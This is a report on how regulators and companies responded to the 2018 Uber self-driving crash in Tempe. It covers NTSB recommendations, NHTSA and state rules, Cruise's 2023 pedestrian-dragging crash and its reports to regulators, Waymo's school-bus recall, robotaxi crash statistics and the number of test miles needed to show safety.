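The NTSB (2023) graded NHTSA's response "unacceptable" in a letter to the federal truck regulator, and it had still not received a response from Arizona more than three years after asking. In June 2026, NHTSA itself still listed recommendations H-19-47 and H-19-48 as open.

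The one closed recommendation was also the easiest to carry out, since the association only had to inform the states and could not make them act. Two months after the crash, it had published guidelines advising each state to choose a lead agency and set up a committee on automated vehicles. It did not advise them to require a safety plan, so the NTSB wrote to it. The closure shows that the association told the states about the recommendation, but the NTSB still reports that many states lack requirements for managing the risks of road tests.

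### Why NHTSA refused to require reports

NHTSA's acting administrator, James Owens, replied on 6 March 2020 that the agency was "not aware of any consensus among the developers of ADS" about how to evaluate such reports for safety (NHTSA 2020). The agency called voluntary disclosure "the best and quickest way" to advance transparency and safety, and said it would reconsider once there was more agreement. It asked the NTSB to classify this as an acceptable response, but the NTSB refused.

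NHTSA was in a difficult position because nobody had an agreed test of how well an ADS recognises a pedestrian. Sumwalt (2019) accepted in his Senate testimony, *Highly Automated Vehicles*, that a "vision test" for these systems would be hard to devise. UL 4600 came out only the month after NHTSA's letter. An agency that approves plans without an agreed standard may approve a poor plan, and the company can then point to the approval after a crash. Federal agencies must also weigh the costs and benefits of safety regulations, as the Eno Center noted, while the NTSB can recommend a measure without doing so.

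But this objection barely applies to H-19-47, which only asked NHTSA to make companies file a report. NHTSA could have required reports before anyone agreed on how to grade them. With a report from every company, it could have compared their methods and asked, for instance, why one put a single operator in each car while another used two. That might even have helped produce the consensus NHTSA was waiting for.

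The objection is stronger against H-19-48, in which the NTSB did ask NHTSA to judge the reports. The NTSB had anticipated this objection. Its investigators conceded that a standard for finished self-driving cars would be complex, but they called a framework for testing "attainable" and proposed that NHTSA look at a company's safeguards as a whole. A reviewer can ask what happens when the software misjudges a pedestrian without knowing how often it does. Uber relied on one person, whom nobody was watching, to notice the error.

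NHTSA also made its review depend partly on agreement among the companies it would regulate, and companies that don't want to file have little reason to agree. The NTSB (2021) wrote that NHTSA's reliance on general, voluntary guidance showed "a willingness to let manufacturers and operational entities define safety".

A minor crash in Las Vegas complicates the NTSB's position as well as NHTSA's. It involved an automated shuttle with no steering wheel, on its first day of service. To import the shuttle, the operator, Keolis, had assured NHTSA in writing that a trained attendant would always be aboard and in a position to take control. The NTSB found that the attendant could not easily reach the manual controller. It cited the case as evidence that NHTSA's view of companies as analysing every risk before driving on public roads was "probably unrealistic". Yet H-19-47 would have made roughly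 this kind of written assurance compulsory, and filing it did not help because nobody had checked it against the vehicle.

### Sixteen reports and 62 permits

By either of two counts, at least seven in ten developers had not submitted a self-assessment to NHTSA when the NTSB finished its report in November 2019. Sixteen had submitted one, while California alone had issued 62 permits for tests with an operator aboard. That comparison is rough because the permit count dates from January 2019 and some permit holders may not have been testing. At a Senate hearing the day after the NTSB adopted its report, senators cited 17 self-assessments among nearly 80 developers.

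The reports that did exist varied greatly in detail and even in the topics they covered, according to the NTSB. Few people seem to have used them. The Eno Center noticed that senators and witnesses at the hearing agreed that Uber had never filed one, although the company had filed one a year earlier and attached an independent review of its safety practices.

At the NTSB's meeting on the crash, Board member Jennifer Homendy blamed the wording of the federal guidance. She said she had spent 14 years writing laws and that "there's a big difference between the words 'should,' 'encourage to' and 'shall'" (FreightWaves, *Uber's "inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal crash*).

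In 2020, NHTSA tried another voluntary scheme, AV TEST, which invited companies to share information about their road tests. The NTSB objected that companies largely ignored the guidelines on what to submit, and that their entries were "generally devoid of technical and safety-relevant information". NHTSA did not evaluate these entries either.

### Arizona, Pennsylvania and California

Because companies had no federal requirement to file a plan, any review before testing depended on the states. In June 2019, 21 states had no rules on testing automated vehicles, and the rules in the other 29, including Arizona, varied widely. The table compares what three states asked of a company that tested with an operator aboard in late 2019.

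| | Arizona | Pennsylvania | California |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permission | None needed | Voluntary permit | Compulsory permit |
| State review | None | Officials could ask for more before approving | Officials could ask for more before approving |
| Earlier testing | No requirement | Simulation and closed course | Controlled conditions |
| The operator | Ordinary traffic law | Training plan, and measures against fatigue and inattention | Special training, and active monitoring of the car |

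Eight days after the crash, Governor Doug Ducey told Arizona's transport department to suspend Uber's permission to test. In October 2018 he created an Institute of Automated Mobility to do research and suggest policy. But he did not change the rules for other developers, and the NTSB pointed out that they could still test in Arizona exactly as Uber had.

Even after Arizona passed its 2021 law on driverless cars, companies could still test with a person in the driver's seat without submitting the application or undergoing the expert review that the NTSB wanted.

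Pennsylvania offers the clearest evidence that the crash changed a government's rules. The state had no guidance on self-driving tests when Uber was testing in Pittsburgh before the crash. It published guidance in July 2018, and members of the task force that wrote it told NTSB investigators that the crash and Uber's testing methods had significantly influenced them. Under the guidance, a developer had to confirm that it met 12 criteria on operators, data recording and the automated driving system, and submit either its federal self-assessment or a plan for reducing risk.

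The speed rule shows the influence of Tempe most directly. To test on roads posted above 25 mph, a company needed either a second person in the front seat or an enhanced training plan for a lone operator. Uber used two people there even at 25 mph. But a company could still have sought permission to repeat the Tempe arrangement, with one person at 45 mph, by offering better training. Uber's operators already had three weeks of training, and lack of training was not the problem in Vasquez's case.

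Pennsylvania's permit was voluntary, but all six companies testing there obtained one because, officials said, they wanted the state's approval. The state asked every company for further documents or clarification before approving any of them. Its transport department had been evaluating safety reports since 2018, even without an agreed measure of how well the software performed, which weakens NHTSA's claim that nobody knew how to evaluate one. This does not prove that the reviews made the tests safer, and the NTSB knew of no thorough study of whether any state's rules worked. In 2022 Pennsylvania passed a law that allowed cars with nobody aboard and required companies to obtain a certificate from the state.

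California had required permits since 2014. Its rules for cars without an operator took effect in April 2018, but the state had approved them in February, before the crash. Companies had to report every collision and, once a year, the number of disengagements, or times the ADS or the operator ended automated driving.

Newspapers and investors ranked companies by these disengagement figures, which gave developers a reason to keep them low. The NTSB cited a 2019 paper by the safety engineers Philip Koopman and Beth Osyk on the unintended effects. A developer can lower its total by setting the system to hand over control later, so that the car keeps driving in situations where a more careful company's car would not. Suppose two cars meet the same ten doubtful situations, and one hands over control in all ten while the other does so in only two. The second looks five times better in the annual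 report, though it may have taken eight more risks. An operator who knows that the company wants a low number may also hesitate to take over when safety requires it.

In 2025 California proposed asking developers for a safety case and replacing the annual disengagement report with more frequent reports on events such as system failures, hard braking and cars getting stuck in the road. Under a state law in force since July 2026, police who see a driverless car break a traffic rule can send the company a notice of non-compliance. California can also withdraw a permit, as it did when it suspended Cruise in 2023. Arizona can stop a company too, but its officials have no application on file showing how the company supervises its operators.

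### The bills that stalled

In September 2017, six months before the crash, the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have required developers to submit a safety assessment to NHTSA, much as the NTSB recommended two years later. But NHTSA could not have made companies wait for it to review the assessment before testing or selling their cars. In return for this light requirement, the bill would have raised the number of vehicles NHTSA could exempt from its standards in stages, from 2,500 a year per manufacturer to 100,000, and removed most of the states' power to regulate the vehicles' design and performance.

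The Senate's version, the AV START Act, passed committee that October but never reached a vote of the full Senate. The Eno Center attributes this to disputes over issues such as liability. Several Democratic senators objected to the bill's safety provisions and wanted to stop companies from using arbitration clauses to keep injured passengers out of court. Their objections began before the Tempe crash, though the crash made the bill harder to defend. Supporters tried to revive the bill at the end of 2018 but failed.

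Congress's failure to pass self-driving legislation had mixed effects on oversight. NHTSA did not gain mandatory reports from companies, though it could not have acted on them in advance. But states like California kept their authority to require permits, and the cap of 2,500 exempted vehicles stayed in place. Federal inaction after Tempe therefore also prevented some deregulation.

In early 2026, House members took up a new SELF DRIVE Act that would have developers prepare a safety case. This would be more demanding than the self-assessment, provided someone outside the company reads it. In *Hit the Road, Mac*, his Senate testimony for the industry's trade association, Farrah (2026) urged senators to include a comprehensive federal framework in that year's transport funding bill. By the time of that hearing, more than eight years after the first House vote, Congress had still not passed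 a general law on self-driving cars.

### From guidance to crash reports

NHTSA and its parent department kept issuing guidance. *Automated Vehicles 3.0*, published seven months after the crash, suggested that states consider requirements for test drivers but gave no specific examples. In December 2020 NHTSA asked for comments on a "framework" for ADS safety, with 25 questions about whether it should rely on guidance, regulation or both. The NTSB answered that NHTSA needed basic safeguards in place before it built a framework. NHTSA did not go on to issue a rule on managing the risks of road tests.

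In 2023, the federal truck regulator repeated Arizona's assumption. It saw no need to change its rules for lower levels of automation, up to Level 3, because a licensed driver would always be behind the wheel. Citing the Tempe crash, the NTSB replied that neither the research nor its own investigations supported this assumption.

The main change in federal oversight came on 29 June 2021, when NHTSA issued its Standing General Order. The order requires more than a hundred named companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system (ADS) or a Level 2 driver-assistance system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The original order gave companies one day to report a serious crash, such as one that killed someone, sent someone to hospital or involved a pedestrian, and ten days to send an update. Companies reported less serious ADS crashes monthly. NHTSA can fine companies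 that fail to comply. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million over reports that didn't mention that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

NHTSA amended the order in August 2021, in 2023 and again in 2025. The 2025 version, issued after the change of administration that January, kept the order in force but weakened it. It gives companies five days instead of one to report serious crashes, sets a $1,000 damage threshold for minor ones, and no longer requires reports of some crashes involving driver assistance in which the only consequence was a tow.

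NHTSA learns things from these reports that it had no regular way of learning in 2018. But a company files them after a crash, and they describe the crash rather than the test programme. If the order had existed in 2017, NHTSA would have received reports on most of Uber's 37 earlier crashes and incidents. An analyst might have asked why other drivers kept rear-ending Uber's cars, but would have learned nothing about the 18 operators whom Uber caught using phones, or about the decision to have operators work alone. The order also matches an older NTSB request more closely than it matches the Tempe recommendations. In 2017, after the fatal Tesla crash in Williston, the NTSB asked NHTSA to make manufacturers report incidents.

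In January 2025 NHTSA formally proposed AV STEP, a programme to review companies' safety processes and collect more data from them. This came closer to recommendation H-19-48, but joining would be voluntary. NACTO, an association of city transport officials, called for strong local oversight and more transparency in its comments on the proposal.

That April a new transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, announced a federal framework for automated vehicles. Its stated aims were to prioritise the safety of vehicles already on the road, remove unnecessary regulatory barriers and enable commercial deployment. Its first measures were the shorter crash reports and a wider exemption programme. The programme now let companies test American-built vehicles that do not meet every federal standard, as they already could with imported ones. The framework did not require anyone to file a safety plan before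 testing.

### How Tesla certified the Cybercab

On 3 September 2026 Tesla put the Cybercab, a two-seat taxi with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, into commercial service in Austin, Texas. Tesla had told NHTSA that it certified the car as meeting all applicable federal safety standards. NHTSA opened an audit covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles the same day, according to its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

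Many federal standards assume that a car has a human driver. A company whose car has no mirrors can apply to NHTSA for an exemption, wait for a decision and accept a cap of 2,500 vehicles a year. Or it can conclude that the mirror standard does not apply to a car that nobody drives, self-certify the car and start selling rides, with no cap or waiting period. NHTSA wants to know how much Tesla's certification depended on such conclusions, and to see the "process and technical data" behind it.

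Tesla decided that its vehicle complied with the standards, members of the public got in, and NHTSA then asked to see the company's reasoning, which is the same order of events as for any ordinary car. The agency did move fast, and ABC News' *Feds open probe into Musk's steering-wheel-free taxis* (2026) reported the audit a day after the launch. NHTSA has not accused Tesla of breaking a rule, and Tesla's reading of the standards may turn out to be correct.

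Even a flawless certification would show little about how the Cybercab drives. The federal standards cover features such as brakes, lights and crash protection, but none sets a minimum for how well an ADS must detect pedestrians or predict their path. Uber's Volvo met every applicable standard when it killed Elaine Herzberg. NHTSA is separately investigating Tesla's software over crashes in poor visibility, including one that killed a pedestrian, and over cars that ran red lights. ABC News also mentions an inquiry into Tesla's failure to report crashes promptly, which concerns the reporting rules described above.

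NHTSA is now loosening some of its vehicle standards. In June 2026 it proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for highly automated cars, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. The next month its head said the agency would "absolutely" consider no longer requiring steering wheels in driverless cars, according to Claims Journal's *US to Explore Allowing Driverless Cars Without Steering Wheels* (2026). These changes need not make anyone less safe, because requiring a pedal that nobody will press makes little sense.

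A week later, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the administration was developing safety requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, a step that could matter more. A binding rule of that kind would fill a gap that predates 2018. It might still leave out test cars that their makers expect to make driving errors, and the safeguards around those cars matter more than how they drive.

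### The defence of light regulation

People who favour light regulation generally don't dispute that safety matters. Owens told the Senate in 2019 that NHTSA would write new standards once the technology had proved itself, and that it had to move slowly to avoid stifling innovation. A rule written in 2018 might have specified sensors or tests that engineers abandoned within a few years, and companies would then have spent money on compliance that could have gone to better software.

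If automated cars crash less often than human drivers, regulation that delays them also leads to deaths they could have prevented. Crashes killed 36,560 people on American roads in 2018. Shepardson (2026) reported in *Waymo to defend self-driving safety record, warn on China* that Waymo told the Senate in 2026 its cars had been in ten times fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers over the same mileage in the same conditions. The comparison is the company's own, but a gap that large would be hard to explain away entirely.

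This argument works better against slowing down finished cars than against checking test programmes, because Waymo's figure does not measure the safety of an unfinished system supervised by a bored operator. The record also does not suggest that permits stop good companies. California had one of the stricter systems in the country, issued 62 permits under it, and gave Waymo its first permit to test without an operator. Strict state rules can, however, push testing into other states. Uber moved cars to Arizona in 2016 after a dispute with California over permits, and a federal requirement would have removed that option.

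The third defence is that NHTSA can order a recall if a vehicle proves unsafe, and Owens assured senators that this power covered software. A recall's great advantage over a permit is that it responds to how the cars behave rather than to what a company wrote beforehand. Companies can often repair a whole fleet of modern cars remotely.

The NTSB called NHTSA's reliance on enforcement "misguided because it relies on waiting for problems to occur". Its best evidence comes from driver-assistance systems. After the 2016 Tesla crash at Williston, it asked NHTSA to verify that these systems work only on the kinds of road they were designed for. NHTSA said it had no plans to do so and would step in if it found a defect. In March 2019 another Tesla driver died in very similar circumstances at Delray Beach, Florida, and the NTSB listed NHTSA's inaction among the contributing causes. Tesla recalled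 about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's checks on drivers, but only in December 2023, more than seven years after Williston.

Waymo's trouble with school buses is a more recent test of recalls. The company issued a recall in December 2025 after its cars had repeatedly driven past buses that were picking up or dropping off children. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026) describes how another Waymo car passed a stopped bus in Austin on 12 January 2026 while children were boarding. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman counts two failed fixes and estimates, very roughly, that Waymo was ten times worse than human drivers at this one task. He also says Waymo refused the local school district's request to keep its cars off the road during school bus hours. No child had been hurt, and Waymo's cars could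 still be safer than human drivers overall. But NHTSA's recall power is supposed to make advance checks unnecessary, and the cars kept passing school buses illegally after the agency had used it.

A recall would have been even less useful in Tempe. It could have changed the software that lost track of Herzberg, if NHTSA had known about the flaw. But recalls address defects in vehicles, so one would not have changed Uber's decisions to have its operators work alone and to leave its recordings unwatched.

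## Whether the changes came from the crash and whether they lasted

By the end of 2018, Uber was testing its cars far more carefully, and by 2019 more states had rules for such tests. The Tempe crash may not have caused these changes, because companies and governments were already changing how they handled self-driving cars. Any changes the crash did cause may also have faded once the news coverage stopped.

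### A test for attribution

A change is more likely to have come from the crash if the people who made it named the crash as a reason. It is less likely to have done so if it was already under way before 18 March 2018, or if companies or states that had no such crash made the same change.

| Change | Under way before? | Crash named as a reason? | Same elsewhere without such a crash? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
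| Uber's new braking software, operator rules and safety department (2018) | No | Yes | In part: Cruise already used two operators | Passes |
| Pennsylvania's testing guidance (July 2018) | No guidance in force | Yes, by members of its task force | In part: California had required permits since 2014 | Passes |
| The AVSC's advice on test operators (2019) | In part: SAE issued guidance in 2015 | Unclear | Yes: Ford, GM and Toyota helped found the group | Plausible |
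| Uber's Safety Case Framework (2019) | In part: Uber went to RAND for help in 2017 | Unclear | Yes: Waymo and Gatik later described safety cases | Unproven |
| California's rules for cars without an operator (April 2018) | Yes, approved in February | No | Yes: California had no such crash | Fails |
| NHTSA's crash-reporting order (2021) | In part: the NTSB asked for incident reports in 2017 | Unclear | Yes: California already required collision reports | Mostly fails |

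The two changes that pass are the ones most directly connected to the crash. Uber fixed the faults that investigators found in its cars, and Pennsylvania wrote its guidance while Uber was preparing to drive again in Pittsburgh. Pennsylvania's task force may have started work before March 2018, but its rule on lone operators above 25 mph is hard to explain without the Tempe crash.

The NTSB wrote that a lack of federal safety regulations and detailed guidance had prompted some other states to develop their own requirements. That explanation has little to do with the crash, since the lack was several years old by then.

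The test can mislead because an official may cite a famous death to justify a rule they already wanted, and a company's lawyers may prefer that nobody mention the death. The third question is also hard to answer for anything after March 2018, because every developer had heard about Tempe and could have learned from it. Rivals' practices before the crash are better evidence. Cruise, for instance, was already putting two people in each test car, so Uber's return to two operators partly brought it back in line with a competitor.

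### The Cruise crash of October 2023

Five and a half years after the Tempe crash, a self-driving car run by Cruise badly injured a pedestrian. General Motors had bought Cruise in 2016 and owned about 79% of it. By 2023 Cruise was running hundreds of cars in San Francisco with nobody at the wheel, and charging for rides. One of them collided with a fire engine on 17 August 2023, a week after the state had allowed Cruise to expand its paid service. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) responded by limiting the number of cars Cruise could run.

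At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light. A woman was crossing the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. During the 2.6 seconds she was walking through the Cruise car's lane, the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. She then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan's driver hit her at 21.7 mph without braking, throwing her in front of the Cruise car, and then fled.

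*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) presents a timeline assembled from the technical investigation that Cruise commissioned. Times are in seconds, measured from when the Cruise car hit the woman.

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her |
| −2.0 | The Cruise software drops its track of her, then detects her only on and off |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead |
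| −0.41 | The software predicts a collision with something it cannot identify |
| −0.25 | It orders steering and braking at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The car stops on top of her |
| 1.83 | It sets off again to pull over, reaching 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, having dragged her 20 feet |

The car moved again because its software had misidentified where it hit her. Just before the impact, the lidars detected only her raised leg, so the software recorded a side collision. Cruise had programmed its cars to pull out of traffic after a side collision but to stay put after a frontal one. The car was already in the outermost lane and had no need to move, but because of a map error the software did not register this. The car stopped only when her body made a wheel slip and the software registered a fault. She survived with severe injuries.

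Investigators disagree about whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent, the engineering firm that Cruise hired, concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman cites a calculation in Exponent's own report that the car would have stopped in time if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. Stopping from 18.4 mph in 21.5 feet takes a deceleration of about 0.53 g if the brakes act at once, or about 0.77 g after a quarter-second delay. A car on a dry road can manage either, so stopping in time seems to have been just possible. Nobody disputes that the car dragged her, and Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

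### Which lessons from Tempe had reached Cruise

Cruise's software handled an unidentified object better than Uber's had. Uber's would not brake hard unless it could avoid the collision altogether. In San Francisco, Cruise's software treated the unknown object in its lane as a possible person and braked hard a quarter of a second before impact, when it could no longer avoid the collision but could still reduce the harm. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) lists this among the few things that went right. It is weak evidence that the Tempe crash changed Cruise's software, since Cruise may have designed it this way before 2018.

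Other faults resembled those in the NTSB's report on the Uber crash. Uber's software discarded a pedestrian's history whenever it changed her label, and Cruise's lost track of a pedestrian it had been following for more than 35 seconds. In both cases the car had recorded enough data to determine that the pedestrian was close by. Cruise's software also took about half a second to order hard braking after the pedestrian entered the car's lane. Koopman connects that delay to the trade-off between quicker braking and fewer false alarms, which had led Uber to add action suppression.

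Cruise had a safety management system, at least on paper, which General Motors mentioned in its annual report for 2022. Cruise also had a written plan for responding to serious crashes, but according to one employee, staff abandoned it that night because it was "too manually intensive". This kind of failure worried critics of voluntary safety frameworks, because a company can have every recommended procedure and still not follow them when it matters.

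Much of what the industry learned from Tempe concerned operators, and Cruise no longer had any in these cars. An operator would have felt the bumps, stopped the car and called an ambulance. A remote assistance centre in Arizona received video within seconds, but the car had started moving again a twentieth of a second after stopping, before anyone could intervene. The centre's staff answered requests from the cars and did not watch them continuously. Koopman found no sign that anyone working for Cruise called the emergency services, and a bystander called them about two minutes after the crash.

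He argues that Cruise removed its operators too early, for business and publicity reasons, despite months of complaints that its cars were blocking fire crews. Tempe showed that an operator does not guarantee safety, but the Cruise emergency would have been much easier for a person to handle. An operator would only have had to realise that the car had just run someone over, whereas the bored operator in Tempe had to notice a hazard within a few seconds.

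### What Cruise told the regulators

Cruise (2024) published the law firm Quinn Emanuel's report on how the company dealt with officials. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. It found that more than 100 Cruise employees had heard about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October, but none of them raised it in the meetings with NHTSA or the California DMV. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself".

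Poor internet connections probably kept officials from seeing the video properly in three meetings. In the meeting with NHTSA, the presenter also paused it at the moment of impact and did not resume it. All but one of the Cruise staff who met the DMV said they had shown the whole video. The DMV disagreed, and a forensic check of the presenter's computer could not establish which account was right. Koopman reports that Cruise staff felt they had "dodged a bullet" when regulators did not ask about the dragging.

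Cruise also had to file written reports under NHTSA's crash-reporting order, which requires details of what happened before, during and after a crash. The first report left out the dragging. A paralegal filed the ten-day update, which said there was nothing new, without a lawyer checking it. Cruise first described the dragging in a report on 3 November, at General Motors' urging. However, it had sent NHTSA the full video on the first day, which makes it less likely that Cruise deliberately planned to deceive that agency.

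The law firm Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that Cruise had set out to mislead them. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith was harsher about how Cruise treated the public. Journalists saw a video that ended before the dragging, and *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (Smith, 2024) argued that Cruise's failure to correct the omission became intentional at some point. Smith also objected that the firm's clients included General Motors, whose internal discussions are missing from the report. He further objected that Cruise had blacked out much of the engineering analysis, including the number of cameras on the car.

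The NTSB had made safety culture and operational safety central to its Tempe investigation. The law firm examined neither at Cruise, considering them a job for engineers, and Exponent excluded them too. As a result, the public knows much more about who sent which message at Cruise on the night of 2 October than about why the company thought its cars were ready to drive without a human driver.

Cruise's managers concentrated on telling people that the Nissan's driver had caused the crash. They had some reason to, because early news reports had left that driver out. But their response resembles the moral crumple zone that Elish described, except that Cruise had no operator of its own to blame and directed attention to the driver of another car instead. Smith pointed out that the popular summary, in which a driverless car dragged a pedestrian, is also incomplete because it omits the Nissan's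 driver.

Cruise also kept its fleet on the road after its crash, whereas Uber had stopped its tests the day after Herzberg died. Cruise's chief executive called the company's crash an "extremely rare event" and cited its overall record, which included more than five million miles without a previous pedestrian injury.

### Penalties and the end of Cruise's robotaxis

The California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October 2023, three weeks after the Cruise crash. The agency's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists several grounds, including that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with a safety driver. Koopman thinks the DMV acted more because it felt misled than because of the crash.

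Cruise then paused its driverless cars across the country and recalled 950 of them to change the software. The chief executive resigned, other staff who had briefed regulators left, and Cruise cut 24% of its workforce. The fines came later:

- California's utilities commission fined Cruise $112,500, the maximum, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days it withheld information, as Claims Journal (2024) reported.
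- NHTSA collected $1.5 million in September 2024 over the incomplete crash reports.
- Federal prosecutors charged Cruise with filing a false record to influence an investigation. They deferred the prosecution for three years in return for $500,000, a safety compliance programme and annual progress reports, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

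These penalties total about $2.1 million, and all of them were for what Cruise reported rather than how its car drove. The injured woman reportedly received a settlement of $8 million to $12 million.

Arizona prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber over the Tempe crash, partly because the state had given the company so few specific duties. By 2023, however, a federal reporting order required Cruise to describe its crashes accurately, and prosecutors could charge it when it failed to do so. Under the attribution test, the Tempe crash contributed little to that order.

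NHTSA's *Consent Order* with Cruise also weakens the agency's reason for not requiring safety reports from every developer, which was the lack of consensus on how to evaluate them. The order required Cruise to report every 90 days on its mileage, software updates, traffic violations and the metrics it used to judge its own safety, which Cruise and NHTSA were to agree on. NHTSA required such reports only from Cruise, which had already misreported a serious crash.

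On 10 December 2024, less than three months after the order, GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis, which left the arrangement with little to cover. GM cited the time and money needed to expand and an increasingly competitive market. Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled* puts Cruise's operating losses since 2016 at more than $10 billion, against revenue of under $500 million. The fines were too small to matter, but the crash probably contributed to the closure because it kept Cruise off the road for months while Waymo expanded. Even without the crash, a business losing that much might have closed.

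### Waymo and the school buses

The latest case concerns Waymo, now the dominant US robotaxi company, and tests whether a recall can fix a known fault. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that school officials recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta.

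Waymo said it had finished installing new software on 17 November 2025, and it filed a formal recall on 10 December. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles (Wilson, 2026, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*). The violations continued, and the NTSB began its own investigation after further incidents in Austin.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether a recall had worked. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes the agency's finding that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified came after the software fix. Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March 2026. NHTSA has not ruled on whether the fix was adequate.

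The rate of violations per mile could have fallen even if most of the violations came after the fix. NHTSA did not publish the total, and the period after the fix was much longer than the few months of school before it. Waymo was also driving more, covering about 30 million miles between the end of December 2025 and some point in February 2026. But Waymo had filed the recall to stop these violations, so any steady run of new violations means the fix was incomplete.

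Waymo's claim about citations also needs care, because schools were closed for part of that time and a car that passes a bus gets a citation only if someone records it and the authorities act. The months since schools reopened in August are more informative. If they stay free of violations, a later change may have worked even though the first did not.

In one Austin case, a Waymo car stopped behind a school bus, received help from a human operator in Michigan, and then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). A person was still involved in the decision, even though the operator was no longer in the car. Companies therefore still have to train and supervise remote operators and check what they do when they help a car.

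Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its*. NHTSA's reporting order mainly covers crashes, so a car that passes a bus without hitting anyone can go unreported. Bystanders' video and a school district's records did more than the order to expose the problem.

### Robotaxi crash rates against human drivers

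Waymo can reasonably answer that its cars crash far less often than people do. Kusano and colleagues (2025), who worked for Waymo, made one of the largest detailed comparisons. It covered 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with no human at the wheel, and compared the rates of eleven types of crash with benchmarks for human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that the study found the biggest reduction in collisions between vehicles at junctions, and also a significant reduction in injury crashes involving only one vehicle.

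An earlier study in the same series, covering 7.1 million miles, found 80% fewer crashes with any reported injury and 55% fewer police-reported crashes. The choice of measure matters, as these figures show, because drivers often don't report minor crashes, while Waymo must report almost every crash. The study's correction for this difference is an estimate.

Insurance claims are a partial check because they don't depend on what a driver tells the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. Property damage claims were 88% lower than for human drivers generally, and injury claims were 92% lower. Compared with people driving recent cars with modern safety features, they were 86% and 90% lower. Waymo staff took part in this research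 too, so it is not fully independent, but a company can shape claims data less easily than its own crash descriptions.

These results are strong evidence about injuries and weaker evidence about deaths. The United States has a little more than one road death per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would be expected to have fewer than one fatal crash in 56.7 million miles. A good average can also include a specific failure. A car that is excellent at junctions but bad at stopping for school buses will still have a very good record if it has not yet hit a child. Cruise's chief executive relied on his company's average when he decided to keep its cars on the road after the October crash.

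A good safety record also can't show whether the Tempe crash made these cars safer. Waymo was running some cars with nobody at the wheel before Herzberg died, and it kept testing after the crash, so its results may come from engineering that was already well under way. It may also have learned from Uber's mistakes without saying so, and the crash rates would look the same in either case.

The companies that remain are also an unrepresentative group. Uber sold its programme and General Motors closed Cruise's, which left Waymo with most of the miles. If the weaker programmes disappear, the industry's average safety improves even if no surviving company has become safer. Evidence about the Tempe crash's influence would have to come from internal test data that developers do not routinely publish, such as how often operators looked away or staff halted a test before and after March 2018.

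## When a single incident brings costly verification

Most of the changes Uber made after the Tempe crash were cheap compared with proving that a self-driving car is safe. A second operator costs a salary, and a camera that detects when a driver looks away costs less. But deaths per mile are so rare that showing a self-driving car to be less deadly than a human driver requires driving an enormous number of miles.

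### How many miles would be enough

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), RAND researchers Kalra and Paddock calculated how far test cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Their benchmark was the 2013 American road death rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They started with the case most favourable to the developer, in which the test cars never kill anyone.

Suppose a car has a probability F of causing a death in any one mile. Its chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ. For a car exactly as deadly as human drivers, F is 0.0000000109. To be 95% confident that its cars are no worse than that, a developer has to keep driving until a car that bad would have had only a 5% chance of a clean record:

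(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − F) ≈ −ln 0.05 ÷ F

The approximation holds because F is tiny. Since −ln 0.05 is about 3, the required distance is 3 divided by F, or about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take twelve and a half years to cover it. If one person died along the way, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles by the same reasoning.

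That only shows the cars are no worse than human drivers. The table gives Kalra and Paddock's results for stronger claims, and for injuries and crashes as well as deaths.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No worse than human drivers, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
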